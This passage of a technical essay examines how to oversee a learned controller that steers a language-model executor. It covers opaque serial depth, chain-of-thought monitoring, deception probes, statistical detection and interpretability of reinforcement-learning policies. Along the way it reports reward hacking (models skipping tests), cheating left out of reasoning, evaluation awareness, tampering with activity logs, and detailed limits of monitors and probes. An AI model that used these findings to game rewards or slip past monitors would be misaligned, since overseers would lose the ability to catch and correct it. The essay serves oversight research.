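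The argument does not apply to the retention controller, because its memory vector goes straight from one contact to the next. A result from contact 1 can therefore feed a calculation at contact 2, and so on up to contact 40, without passing through a token.

### Measuring the room for unwritten reasoning

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, turn the argument into a number. They treat a network as a circuit of simple operations, most of which combine two numbers. The depth of a circuit is the number of operations on its longest path from input to output, so operations that can run side by side count only once. For a network that computes a function $f$,

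$$\text{Depth}(f) = \min_{C}\ \max_{P \in C}\ \text{Length}(P),$$

where $C$ ranges over circuits that compute $f$ and $P$ over the paths through each circuit. A limit on the circuit's size rules out giant tables of precomputed answers. The next step is to mark the points that people can read, such as tokens. Opaque serial depth is the greatest depth that the system can reach between one set of readable points and the next.

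Two rules cover most of the depth calculation. Multiplying two numbers, adding two numbers or applying a function to one number has a depth of 1. Summing $n$ numbers has a depth of $\log_2 n$, rounded up, because the circuit can add them in pairs, then add the results in pairs, and so on. A neuron that weights four inputs, sums them and applies an activation function therefore has a depth of $1 + 2 + 1 = 4$.

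Brown-Cohen and colleagues applied these rules to Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google. $T$ is the number of tokens in the context.

| Model | Layers | Depth | Depth at maximum context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | $4370 + 8\log_2 T$ | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | $6036 + 10\log_2 T$ | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | $8482 + 16\log_2 T$ | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | $11322 + 20\log_2 T$ | 11,662 |

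These are upper bounds, since nobody has a practical way to find the shallowest equivalent circuit. Doubling the context length adds only 8 to the depth of the smallest model and 20 to that of the largest.

Recurrent networks behave differently. With $L$ layers, $T$ time steps and vectors of $D$ numbers, their depth is

$$O\big((L+T)\log D\big),$$

which means that it grows at most in proportion to the expression in brackets times $\log D$. Every move along a path goes either up one layer or forward one time step, so the layers and time steps add up. For a transformer that writes readable tokens, the corresponding expression is $O(L(\log T + \log D))$, where $T$ appears only inside a logarithm. If a system stores unreadable activations and keeps building on them from one query to the next, no bound in terms of $L$, $T$ and $D$ exists at all.

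### The retention controller by the same rules

Give the retention controller a memory of 256 numbers and the simplest recurrent update:

$$m_t = \tanh(W m_{t-1} + U x_t + b).$$

Weighting the old memory values requires a circuit depth of 1, and summing 256 products requires 8. Adding the new data's contribution, which the circuit can prepare in parallel, requires 1. The tanh function requires another 1, for a total of 11 per step.

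Two common alternatives, the LSTM and the GRU, use gates, multipliers between 0 and 1 that control how much of the memory to keep. An LSTM needs 11 operations to compute its gates, 2 to update its memory and 2 to produce its output. A GRU in its original form needs 11 operations to compute one gate, 1 to apply it to the memory, 11 to compute a candidate for the new memory from the result, and 2 to blend the old and new versions.

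| Memory update | Depth per step | 40 contacts | 1,000 steps | Steps needed to exceed Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 11 | 440 | 11,000 | 1,061 |
| LSTM | 15 | 600 | 15,000 | 778 |
| GRU | 25 | 1,000 | 25,000 | 467 |

The rule of thumb of 25 operations per step, or 25,000 for 1,000 steps, is right for a GRU but more than double the correct figure for a plain recurrent layer.

With only 40 contacts, the retention controller has less than a quarter of the depth of a single pass through Gemma 3 1B, whichever update it uses. If a language network first turns the drafts into numbers, that network's depth counts only once, because the longest path goes through it at the first contact and then continues through the controller's memory. An auditor who relied on this measure would see nothing unusual about the customer example. But if a controller never cleared its memory and made one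 decision a minute, even the plain version would exceed the depth of Gemma 3 27B in under 18 hours.

### Redwood's version

Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, set a standard for which points count as readable. Their paper comes from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. An output qualifies if it meets three conditions:

- The model learned in pretraining to produce human-understandable material at that point, such as text, code or images.
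- Its possible outputs do not include new symbols or vectors that lack such a meaning.
- Nobody has modified the model to treat the outputs as a different kind of data, such as a code for its own activations.

An output still qualifies after ordinary reinforcement learning, even if the training makes the text illegible in practice. A developer can therefore work out the depth from the design before training starts, but a low depth does not guarantee readable reasoning.

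Sheffield and colleagues also count any function of two 32-bit numbers as one operation, which helps reduce the bound for Gemma 3 1B from 4,490 to 1,954. The bound for the plain recurrent layer falls only from 11 to 9 per step, because it has fewer operations to merge. A thousand steps of memory are then 4.6 times as deep as Gemma 3 1B, compared with 2.4 times under the original rules, so comparisons between architectures are rough.

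In a mixed system, where a hidden state runs alongside readable text, the path through the hidden state still counts in full toward depth. So a firm could not reduce its controller's depth by having the executor write more.

The type of memory does matter. Without the tanh, the update above is linear, and a circuit can combine 1,000 linear updates in pairs, just as it adds numbers. That takes ten rounds of about ten operations each, or roughly 100 instead of 11,000. Sheffield and colleagues reason similarly about Mamba, a language model design that usually runs one step at a time but has an equivalent parallel form. They rate its depth as only moderately higher than a transformer's.

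### An interface can weaken the argument for the executor too

When a controller picks drafts or gives written instructions, the executor remains an ordinary transformer, and long reasoning still has to go through its tokens. A controller that changes activations can remove this safeguard by reading a late layer of the executor and altering an earlier layer at the next token. This lets information pass from late layers back to earlier ones without going through the tokens, which it can't do in an ordinary transformer.

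If a controller reads from the top of Gemma 3 1B and writes to the middle, each token adds about 2,200 operations to an unbroken opaque path under Brown-Cohen and colleagues' rules. A 200-token reply therefore adds about 440,000 operations.

CoLA's policy picks a code for each token based on the earlier text, so one choice can affect the next only through readable tokens. The internal reinforcement learning system, by contrast, reads the residual stream and has a recurrent memory. Anyone who applied that design to a language model would need to check which layer the controller reads and which one it changes.

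### What depth leaves out

A controller can have very little opaque serial depth and still leave no record of why it made a choice. The selection head in Fugu, Sakana AI's model-picking product, keeps no memory between turns. A head of this kind with 1,024 inputs adds only about a dozen sequential operations to the small language model beneath it. An overseer could verify this and still not know why the head selected one model over another.

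Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that a readable point shows only part of a computation. Their example is a text diffusion model, which revises a whole passage in rounds. If one round contains the answer 8 and the next contains 7, a reader can tell that the best guess changed but not why. Ordinary chain of thought tends to be more informative because it imitates how people explain their reasoning, but depth does not measure this difference in informativeness.

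Another limit is that a trained controller may not have to plan while it runs. Complexity theorists believe that shallow circuits cannot solve certain problems, including planning in Markov decision processes, the mathematical setting of reinforcement learning. This is reassuring about a shallow system that has to plan from scratch, but training can find the vague-draft habit by searching over thousands of customers. The controller then only has to recognise a price question and raise one score. Sheffield and colleagues leave training out of their measure of depth, so the search does not add to it.

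They are most concerned about harmful tasks that need long reasoning at run time, such as setting up a hidden copy of an AI system inside a company. The retention strategy needs almost no such reasoning, so its low depth is little reassurance.

### Whether to exempt a narrow controller

Depth can also make a harmless component look worrying. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open language model, runs two iterative normalisation routines in each of its 61 layers. Together these routines add 12,200 to the model's depth, although each works on only 16 numbers and has no learned parameters. Sheffield and colleagues regard this as a flaw in their definition of depth.

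They also advise companies to leave out models that are not general-purpose, such as those that cannot do mathematics and coding. If a language model has an image generator attached, they would count the two separately and worry less about the generator's depth. Their reason is that today's generators mostly produce the final output and do not take part in a tight feedback loop that improves the system's general reasoning.

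The retention controller could reasonably qualify for this exemption. One plain memory update takes about 131,000 multiplications and additions, so 1,000 updates take about 131 million. A language model with a billion parameters uses roughly 2 billion to produce a single token. The controller can run many updates in sequence, but each involves little computation, so it is unlikely to work out an elaborate new plan by itself. However, unlike DeepSeek's routines, its memory update has 65,536 weights that training adjusts towards a goal.

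The case for exemption is weaker when the executor is a general agent with tools. Suppose a controller has it analyse a market, keeps a trace of the answer in memory, and uses that trace to choose the next request. The image generator has no such feedback loop. Each request and answer may be readable, but the link between them is in the controller's memory. A narrow controller in this loop should count as part of a general-purpose system, even though it could not pass a mathematics test.

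Sheffield and colleagues propose a second measure, the total computation of all the parts that communicate without readable text. If the controller picks finished drafts, its memory's 131 million operations make up most of that total. If it steers activations, the executor's computation counts as well. Reporting both measures would distinguish a small selector from a large system with a small controller at the top.

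### What the executor's reasoning can reveal

The executor's weights $\phi$ are fixed. If the situation $s_t$ and the instruction $o_t$ include everything it receives, the controller's parameters $\theta$ make no further difference to what it writes, $x_t$, including its reasoning:

$$p(x_t \mid s_t, o_t, \theta) = p_\phi(x_t \mid s_t, o_t).$$

To an overseer who already knows the situation and the instruction, the executor's reasoning therefore provides no further evidence about the controller's goal.

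In one test that Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe, researchers change something in a model's prompt, and a classifier has to detect the change from the chain of thought. In the customer example, researchers could replace a harmless controller with a harmful one. At the first contact, the executor would receive the same input either way, so no classifier could beat chance, however candid the reasoning. At later contacts, the correspondence would differ because different messages had gone out, but an overseer could read those messages directly.

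The reasoning can still make the evidence easier to notice. Suppose the firm changes the interface so that the controller chooses from a menu of instructions, one of which is "reassure the customer and avoid specifics". When a customer asks about a price rise, the executor might write that it takes the instruction to mean leaving out the new price, but that the customer asked for that figure and the reply could mislead them. The overseer learns how the executor interpreted the instruction and that it had doubts. If such doubts appear mainly with one menu item, and the controller keeps choosing that item for price questions, the firm has good reason to investigate the controller.

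The chain of thought most easily reveals harmful content in the task itself. An executor instructed to tell customers that they cannot cancel would probably comment on this in its reasoning, but it would not comment on a strategy made up of 40 individually acceptable choices. When the controller gives instructions by changing the executor's activations, the executor's text may also be the only readable trace of what the controller asked for.

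Reading the reasoning can work well when the executor takes a shortcut of its own. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues used GPT-4o to monitor a stronger OpenAI model while it trained on coding tasks. The stronger model had learned to pass without doing the work, either by quitting before all the tests had run or by triggering an error that skipped them. A monitor that read the model's reasoning as well as its actions caught 95 percent of these cases, compared with 60 percent for one that saw only actions and outputs. In another case, the model wrote that it could "fudge" a function so that it always returned true.

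In that experiment, the reward trained the same network that wrote the reasoning. When a model writes that it will skip some tests, it becomes more likely to skip them, so the text helps produce the action. When a controller picks among finished drafts, the executor's reasoning does not help produce the controller's choice in this way. The 95 percent figure is therefore relevant to the executor's misconduct, not the controller's.

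### How reliable reasoning text is in language models alone

Even for the executor, the evidence has become less favourable. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) drew on 25 expert interviews and concluded that the foundations of current oversight are likely to erode unless developers act. Jordan Taylor, the lead author, personally thought that overseers could still usually catch AI systems that deliberately misbehaved, for example by reading their chain of thought. By December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of the properties that monitorability depends on were weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated.

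One of these properties is the need to write reasoning down. AISI gave models mathematics problems to solve without writing any working, and measured difficulty by how long a strong competition student would need. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take the student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. No model that AISI had tested earlier solved problems that would take the student more than about 6 minutes.

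*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) covers a wider range of tasks. It measures the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time without a chain of thought. The best guess for Astra is 15 to 40 minutes, compared with 3 minutes for GPT-5.5. The estimate is uncertain because Astra scored at least 98 percent on ten of the 37 benchmarks, and the suite had too few long tasks to show where it would fail. The researchers therefore added ten imaginary benchmarks of longer tasks and assumed that Astra would score zero on them. For the short-answer tasks, this lowered the estimate from 150 minutes to 19. A commenter questioned the assumption, and the researchers agreed that the suite needs real tasks of that length.

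The scores on individual benchmarks don't depend on the imaginary tasks. All are percentages, without written reasoning:

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Following a chain of look-ups | 63 | 100 |
| ARC-AGI-1 (abstract puzzles) | 28 | 92 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (harder abstract puzzles) | 1 | 55 |
| Competition mathematics | 39 | 77 |
| Sudoku | 25 | 31 |

Greater depth may explain part of the improvement. OpenAI's chief scientist has said the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, and Sheffield and colleagues think Astra could be two or three times as deep as the OpenAI models that came just before it. But depth is not the only factor, because Astra's score in competition mathematics rose by 12 points when the researchers added 500 counting numbers to the end of each prompt. The numbers contained no reasoning and would hardly change the depth of a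 standard transformer, but they gave the network more positions at which to compute in parallel.

This matters for hierarchical systems because a controller tends to break a long job into short ones. An executor as capable as Astra might draft a customer message, which takes a person a few minutes, without writing any reasoning. A single agent that had to plan all 40 contacts would be more likely to need written steps. Dividing the work can therefore weaken the argument for the executor as well, even though its architecture has not changed.

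Models have also gained more control over what they write in their chains of thought. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI found that reasoning models struggled to control their chains of thought, even when told they were being monitored. In AISI's December results, as reported by 凤凰网, recent models were better at leaving out specified content when instructed to, but still had difficulty doing so over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested only explicit instructions and gave no figures for how often models leave out content in ordinary use. Executors that write short passages of reasoning would have less difficulty leaving things out.

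Sometimes the relevant reasoning is missing even without such an instruction. AISI also tested whether models would cheat, meaning pursue a goal by unintended or unauthorised means. Every model in the test tried to cheat, often without mentioning it in the chain of thought. Models may also behave differently under observation. In 96 percent of runs in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. OpenAI found that its agents wrote much less reasoning when they knew about a monitor.

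Other evidence supports monitoring the chain of thought. Some of OpenAI's agents tried to alter records of their own activity, but their reasoning about it stayed readable, and the evaluation organisation METR found no evidence that any agent had successfully tampered with its reasoning. AISI still considers monitoring useful, particularly for misbehaviour that is hard to hide or takes long reasoning to carry out.

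OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) traces the decline to ordinary ways of improving models. Better text prediction in pretraining and certain changes to architecture let models do more without written reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase a model's control over its chain of thought. OpenAI expects models to become harder to monitor in this way as they grow more capable. A firm that keeps the same controller but switches to its supplier's latest language model could therefore lose some of its ability to oversee the executor, and would need to repeat its monitoring tests after each upgrade.

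## What monitoring messages and actions can catch

The executor's reasoning may not reveal the controller's aim, so an overseer also has to look at what the system sends and does. In the customer example, a monitor could check whether a message is harmful in itself, whether the executor wrote it sincerely, or whether a sequence of messages serves a purpose that nobody at the firm approved. A reader can often judge harm from a single message. Judging sincerity requires evidence of what the executor represents as true, and the purpose may become clear only when someone compares many messages with the drafts the controller did not choose.

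### How far selection can shift a single message

Suppose a monitor raises an alarm on a share $p$ of the executor's drafts, and the controller picks one of $n$ independent drafts. The chosen draft can raise an alarm only if at least one of the $n$ drafts does, so

$$P(\text{alarm}) \;\le\; 1-(1-p)^n \;\le\; np.$$

With eight drafts and a 1 percent alarm rate, the middle expression is 7.7 percent and the right-hand one is 8 percent. However strongly the reward favours alarming messages, on average at most 8 percent of the messages the firm sends will raise an alarm. The same limit applies to anything a single draft can contain, including harm that the monitor misses. If 0.2 percent of drafts contain such harm, selection can raise that share to at most 1.6 percent of the messages sent.

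*BOND* (2024) contains a formula that leads to the same limit. It covers a selector that always takes the highest-scoring of $n$ drafts, which sends text $y$ with probability

$$\pi_{\text{best}}(y) = \pi(y)\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_{<}(y)^{\,i-1}\, p_{\le}(y)^{\,n-i}.$$

Here $\pi(y)$ is the executor's probability of writing $y$, $p_<(y)$ is the chance that another draft scores lower than $y$, and $p_\le(y)$ is the chance that it scores no higher than $y$. The sum has $n$ terms, each at most 1, so no text becomes more than $n$ times as likely as it was under $\pi$.

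A controller can come close to the limit. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) models each draft's rank as a random number between 0 and 1, and the selector keeps the draft with the highest number. If the alarming drafts make up the top 1 percent of the ranking, the selector misses them only when all eight numbers fall below 0.99. That happens 92.3 percent of the time, so the selector picks an alarming draft 7.7 percent of the time.

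The firm can calculate this limit without understanding the controller, but it has to measure $p$ in the situations the controller could create. If drafts to angry customers raise alarms 5 percent of the time, a controller that made customers angry could push the alarm rate for messages to them to 34 percent. The number $n$ must also include every draft the controller could have used. If the controller can reject all eight drafts and ask for more, up to five rounds in total, $n$ is 40.

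Other interfaces need different tests. If the controller picks from a menu of instructions and the executor writes one reply, the firm can test each instruction separately, because the overall alarm rate cannot exceed the highest rate for any single instruction. If the controller instead changes the executor's activations, tests of the unaltered executor do not bound the alarm rate.

The controller's choice of drafts can also lower the alarm rate almost to zero. This may be good, as when the controller avoids rude drafts, or it may mean that the controller has learned what triggers the monitor. A firm can at least detect the drop by running the monitor on rejected drafts too. If 1 percent of drafts raise alarms, a controller choosing at random would send 299 messages in a row without an alarm less than 5 percent of the time.

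### Watching an agent's actions

When the executor has tools, a monitor can check what it does with them. The check works the same way whichever layer was behind the action, since deleting a customer's records without permission is a violation regardless. Taylor and colleagues write that action-only monitoring, which ignores reasoning text, provides a basic level of protection where harmful actions are obviously incriminating, but they do not consider it sufficient. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* reports that the experts interviewed for their study disagreed on this point, partly about extra safeguards such as blocking or undoing suspicious actions.

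Most of the measurements come from agents in which a single language model both has the goal and acts on it. METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) gave agents a main task, such as finding the number of votes cast in an Austrian election, and a hidden side task, such as installing a software package with a known security flaw. Other language models acted as monitors, reading the transcripts and rating how suspicious each one was. METR set the threshold so that each monitor flagged 5 percent of innocent runs.

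When GPT-5 completed its side task, monitors caught it 80 percent of the time on average if they could see its reasoning, and 52 percent if they could not. These figures are rough because the test used only six main tasks and nine side tasks, and the agents had no training for this kind of work. The strongest monitors caught nearly all the side tasks that took several visible steps. They mostly failed on runs where one small action was enough, and some monitors flagged an odd action but classified it as harmless. The retention controller's choices are all small actions that do not look odd.

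The extra 28 points came from text written by a network that had the side task in its instructions. *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026) similarly reports that access to reasoning helped when an agent revealed its side task there but left no evidence in its tool calls. An executor that never received the side task could not reveal it in its reasoning, so reading that reasoning would add little to watching its actions.

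Visible output can also become less informative when the executor's design changes. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) studies models that run the same layers several times for each token. Monitors did much worse when they saw only actions and final answers than when they saw the reasoning. In several examples from one small model, more loops led to shorter final answers that no longer mentioned the hint they relied on, although the reasoning still did. Among larger models, recent ones evade action-only monitors more often than earlier ones did, according to AISI findings reported by 凤凰网.

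### A sincere executor in a dishonest system

Suppose the firm adds a line to the executor's prompt for the controller to fill in, and the controller enters "no price change planned" although the firm's database shows an increase next month. The executor tells the customer that the price will stay the same. The statement is false and the customer may rely on it, but the executor has written what its information supports.

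Lie detectors test for something else. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, train probes to detect knowing falsehoods, which are statements that a model makes while believing them to be false. They accept three kinds of evidence that a model believes something:

- Its context contains clear evidence for the claim, such as the result of a database query.
- It reliably states the claim once researchers remove some pressure to deny it.
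- It could not have done well in training without learning the claim.

By the first test, the executor believes that no price change is coming, so its message is not a knowing falsehood and a perfect probe would not flag it. A knowing falsehood, as defined here, can also happen to be true. If the executor ignored the line in its prompt and warned the customer about the increase, a perfect probe would flag that message, even though it would be the only accurate one in the exchange.

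If the executor's input is the same whether or not the database shows an increase, no probe of its activations can detect the difference. The firm would have to compare the line in the prompt with the database, which is an ordinary fact check on the interface.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, use a definition that could catch some false premises. They count a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant with no incentive to lie, even if the prompt has given it a role with other beliefs. A model that claims in the role of a flat-earther that the Earth is flat is therefore lying. This helps with false premises about matters of general knowledge. The model has no default belief about what one customer will pay next month.

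The vague drafts in the original customer example do not even need a false premise, and Hollinsworth and colleagues explicitly exclude misleading but true statements. A probe would also pass a promise like Cicero's in the Edinburgh example, which matched the plan when the language model wrote it. In each case the executor is sincere, but the system as a whole still gives someone a false belief.

### What deception probes can do

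Within those limits, probes have become quite good. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained theirs on 163,016 transcripts, and made about three quarters of them by adding follow-up questions to existing datasets. In a typical example, a user asks "Did you answer accurately?" and the assistant replies truthfully or falsely. To monitor an agent, they insert a question after each tool call, such as whether the agent did anything the user had not asked for. They fill in "yes" and then "no" as the answer, and compare the probe's scores for the two.

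AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen bad example scores higher than a randomly chosen good one, so guessing gives 50 percent. On SHADE-Arena, a set of agent tasks with hidden side tasks, the best probe reached an AUROC of 98.7 percent, compared with 97.7 percent for the best language model that monitored actions alone. On BashArena, a similar test, the figures were 98.0 and 97.6 percent.

The difference is larger at a threshold that a firm might use. With false alarms on 1 percent of innocent steps, one type of probe flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the suspect steps by the agent Qwen3.5-397B than a monitor built on the model Kimi K3. In the customer example, if 1 percent of innocent messages set off an alarm, a firm with 10,000 customers and 40 contacts with each would still have to look into 4,000 false alarms, and a third of its customers would be involved in at least one.

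In these tests, the agents' instructions included the side task, so the probes read a network that had information about what it was hiding. An executor under a separate controller may lack that information. A smaller experiment by Hollinsworth and colleagues comes closer to that situation. They trained a model to steer business customers towards a fictional cloud provider, Bird Labs, and to deny doing so, while behaving normally with users on the free tier. The probe caught 94 percent of the model's denials to business customers, with 2 percent false alarms, but 2 percent of the same denials to free users.

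Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model's free-tier persona does not "believe" it has the goal. The weights were the same in both cases, so a probe can miss a goal that is present in the network if the context does not elicit it.

Probes still have advantages over reading the text. Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested them on models developed in China that gave false answers to politically sensitive questions. On all but the smallest model, every type of probe separated the false answers from the truthful ones with an AUROC of at least 98 percent. A text monitor built on a similar model might accept the false answers.

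Other probes have done much worse under closer testing. von Klinski and colleagues collected 8,916 answers from three language models, half of them truthful and half in the role of someone such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They then tried probes from earlier work. The table shows some of the AUROC scores, as percentages, for Llama 3.3 70B:

| What the probe was trained on | Truth and falsehood under different prompts | Both under the same role prompt | Obedience test |
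|---|---|---|---|
| Simple true and false statements in a chat | 89.9 | 88.5 | 10.5 |
| Facts after an instruction to be honest or dishonest | 86.2 | 43.8 | 17.0 |
| Answers followed by "Did you lie?" | 90.1 | 32.8 | 14.1 |
| Pairs of truthful and dishonest replies to one prompt | 90.6 | 90.1 | 3.2 |
| Simple statements, plus answers under an order to be wrong | 98.0 | 97.6 | 100.0 |

In the first column of results, a probe can do well just by detecting the role prompt. Without that clue, in the next column, two of the probes fall below chance. In the obedience test, the correct answer breaks a formatting instruction and the wrong answer follows it, so a score near zero means that the probe consistently rated the wrong answer as more truthful.

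That failure matters here because the executor's job is to follow instructions. If a controller told it to make a false claim, a probe that detects obedience rather than truth could pass the message even though the executor's activations contained the correct answer. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) explains how training can produce such a probe. When all the training examples come from contexts where the model should answer truthfully, the true answer is always the one the task calls for, so the probe can learn to detect either and fit the data equally well. Earlier probes had scored between 96 and 99.9 percent on deception that their developers held back from training. The same paper cites a score of 37.4 percent in other work on prompted deception.

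Von Klinski and colleagues designed the probe in the last row. Its perfect score on the obedience test is unsurprising, because they designed its training data to separate truth from obedience. Its scores on the role prompts, which stayed above 90 percent on all three language models, are better evidence. They expect that other confusions remain to be found. Their comparison did not include the probes from *Telling FIBS*, so we don't know how those would do on the obedience test.

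### Finding a purpose in many messages

AISI says monitoring should detect unsanctioned strategies as well as mistakes and unauthorised actions. The limit on single messages gives little protection against such strategies. Choosing one of eight drafts can make an outcome at most eight times as likely as a random pick would. Over 40 contacts, that bound grows to $8^{40} = 2^{120}$, or 120 bits of choice, so it rules out almost nothing.

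Suppose that 30 percent of drafts are vague and that a customer asks about prices ten times. If the controller picked drafts at random, all ten replies would be vague about six times in a million. If it always chose a vague draft when it had one, all ten would be vague 55 percent of the time. No single reply would be unusual, since vague drafts are common.

An overseer can detect this by pooling messages. Take a weaker preference, which raises the share of vague messages from 30 to 45 percent. With $p_0$ for the original share and $p_1$ for the new one, the number of messages needed is roughly

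$$n \approx \left(\frac{z_\alpha\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + z_\beta\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_1-p_0}\right)^2 = \left(\frac{1.645\times 0.458 + 1.282\times 0.497}{0.15}\right)^2 \approx 86.$$

The value $z_\alpha = 1.645$ gives a one-sided test with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, and $z_\beta = 1.282$ gives a 90 percent chance of detecting a real shift. Eighty-six messages is about as many as the firm sends to two customers, but it should sample them from many customers so that they are close to independent.

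The calculation assumes that the overseer knows the original 30 percent. The messages the firm sent cannot supply that figure, because the controller has already selected them. The firm therefore needs to log the rejected drafts. With all eight on file, an overseer can also allow for the fact that some questions attract vague drafts anyway. Let $q_t$ be the share of the drafts at contact $t$ that are vague, and let $x_t$ be 1 if the chosen one is vague and 0 if not. If the controller ignores vagueness, then

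$$Z = \frac{\sum_t (x_t - q_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t q_t(1-q_t)}}$$

will exceed 1.645 only about 5 percent of the time. If the firm kept the prompts but not the drafts, it could run the frozen executor again to estimate $q_t$, as long as the supplier still offered the same model.

The overseer also has to know what to look for. Testing many features takes relatively little extra data, since a test strict enough to cover 1,000 features at once needs about 260 messages instead of 86. A preference that appears only in certain situations is harder to find. Suppose the controller favours vague drafts only when customers ask about prices, which happens in one contact in ten. An overseer who knows this needs 86 price questions, or about 860 contacts. An overseer who pools all contacts needs about 8,100, because the overall share of vague messages rises only from 30 to 31.5 percent. If the controller also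 reduced its share of vague drafts at other times from 30 to 28.3 percent, the overall share would not change, and the pooled data would not reveal the pattern however many messages the overseer collected.

The developers of the draft-choosing Werewolf agent also used pooling, and found that training had changed the Doctor's first move. They knew to check that move because the game has a best first move for the Doctor. Nobody has a comparable list of good and bad choices for customer correspondence. Systems that choose between models, such as Fugu, are harder to check this way because only the chosen model runs, so there are no rejected drafts to log.

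A significant result does not prove misconduct, because the firm trained the controller to have preferences. An overseer should expect to find some harmless ones, such as a preference for short messages on weekdays. The controller might also pick vague drafts only because they tend to be shorter, which the overseer could check by comparing drafts of similar length. Someone at the firm then has to decide whether the preference is acceptable, which is easier if the firm wrote down beforehand which features the controller may use.

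Some companies already have staff and software that could do this kind of work. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes layers of monitoring, starting with activation probes and a model-based reviewer, followed by an investigative agent and automated investigation, and then a human response. In the customer example, a probe or reviewer that checked one conversation at a time would detect little. An investigator would need access to many conversations and their rejected drafts, and a reason to ask about price questions in particular.

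## Reading a policy that does not use language

An overseer can learn from logs of messages and rejected drafts that the retention controller favours vague replies, but only if they think to check for vagueness. Someone with access to the controller's weights can also examine the network itself. Most experiments of this kind use policies that play games or control simulated robots. Like the retention controller, these policies learned from reward and never from text, but few use a language model.

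### What is lost and what is gained

A language model's last layer converts the residual stream into a score for every token in its vocabulary. Researchers can apply the same conversion to an earlier layer and get a list of words, which often hints at what the network is computing there. The retention controller's last layer converts its memory into scores for eight drafts, so the same method produces only a draft number from one to eight.

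A controller's concepts also may not match any human word. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes what people represent, $H$, from what a machine represents, $M$. It argues that most interpretability research looks only at the overlap and neglects what only the machine represents, $M - H$. The retention controller might sort customers by a mixture of reply time, message length and day of the week that nobody has a name for. A researcher who tested only for "angry" and "confused" would miss it.

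A small controller has practical advantages. It has a short, known list of inputs and takes almost no compute to run, so a researcher can change one input at a time and record thousands of responses. The firm also wrote the reward used to train it. Many reinforcement learning methods also train a critic, which predicts future reward from the current state. In the customer example, a critic would give a running estimate of the chance that the customer renews.

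### Finding plans in a Sokoban agent

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable, and good players plan ahead. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for such plans in a recurrent network that had learned the game from reward alone, with no built-in simulator. The network has three layers and runs through them three times before each move. Each layer stores 32 numbers for every square of an eight-by-eight board.

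They guessed that the network might represent two facts about each square: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each fact has five possible values, the four directions and "never". The labels came from what the agent went on to do in the rest of the game. For each value $k$, a linear probe computes a score from the 32 numbers $g$ at that square,

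$$l_k = w_k^\top g,$$

and predicts the value with the highest score. Five values and 32 numbers make 160 parameters, too few to learn Sokoban strategy.

The probes were trained on 3,000 games and did far better on new games than similar probes that saw only the board. This comparison matters because a probe can sometimes work out the answer itself from the input. When Bush and colleagues drew the probes' predictions as arrows on the board, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

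To test whether the agent used this information, they edited it. They designed levels with a short route and a long one, where the agent normally took the short one. They then added the probe's "never" vector at squares on the short route and a direction vector at the start of the long one:

$$g' = g + w_k.$$

An intervention counted as a success if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they repeated the test with vectors from untrained probes. The table shows success rates over 200 levels of each type, as percentages:

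| Route and vectors | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own route, trained probes | 94.6 | 90.1 | 98.8 |
| Agent's own route, untrained probes | 33.7 | 29.8 | 27.8 |
| Route of a box, trained probes | 56.2 | 72.7 | 80.6 |
| Route of a box, untrained probes | 31.5 | 30.9 | 4.1 |

The untrained vectors worked nearly a third of the time in most rows, so a researcher who tested only the trained vectors could mistake the effect of a crude disturbance for control of the plan. The trained vectors did much better in every layer, which is good evidence that the plan influences what the agent does.

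Bush and colleagues also made the agent wait for five moves at the start of a game. During the wait, the plans they decoded became better predictions of its later moves. An overseer who watched only the moves would not have seen this improvement.

### From probes to the mechanism

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues studied a separately trained network of the same design and read its plans without probes. The network's hidden state has 96 channels, each holding one number per square. They inspected every channel by hand and found 59 that store routes. For example, a high value in a "right" channel means that a box on that square will go right.

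They checked this by erasing what selected channels had carried over from the previous step. Erasing the 59 route channels cut the share of puzzles solved by 57.6 percentage points, compared with 10.5 points for the other 37 channels. To compare groups of equal size, they also erased a random 37 of the route channels, which cut the share by 41.3 points.

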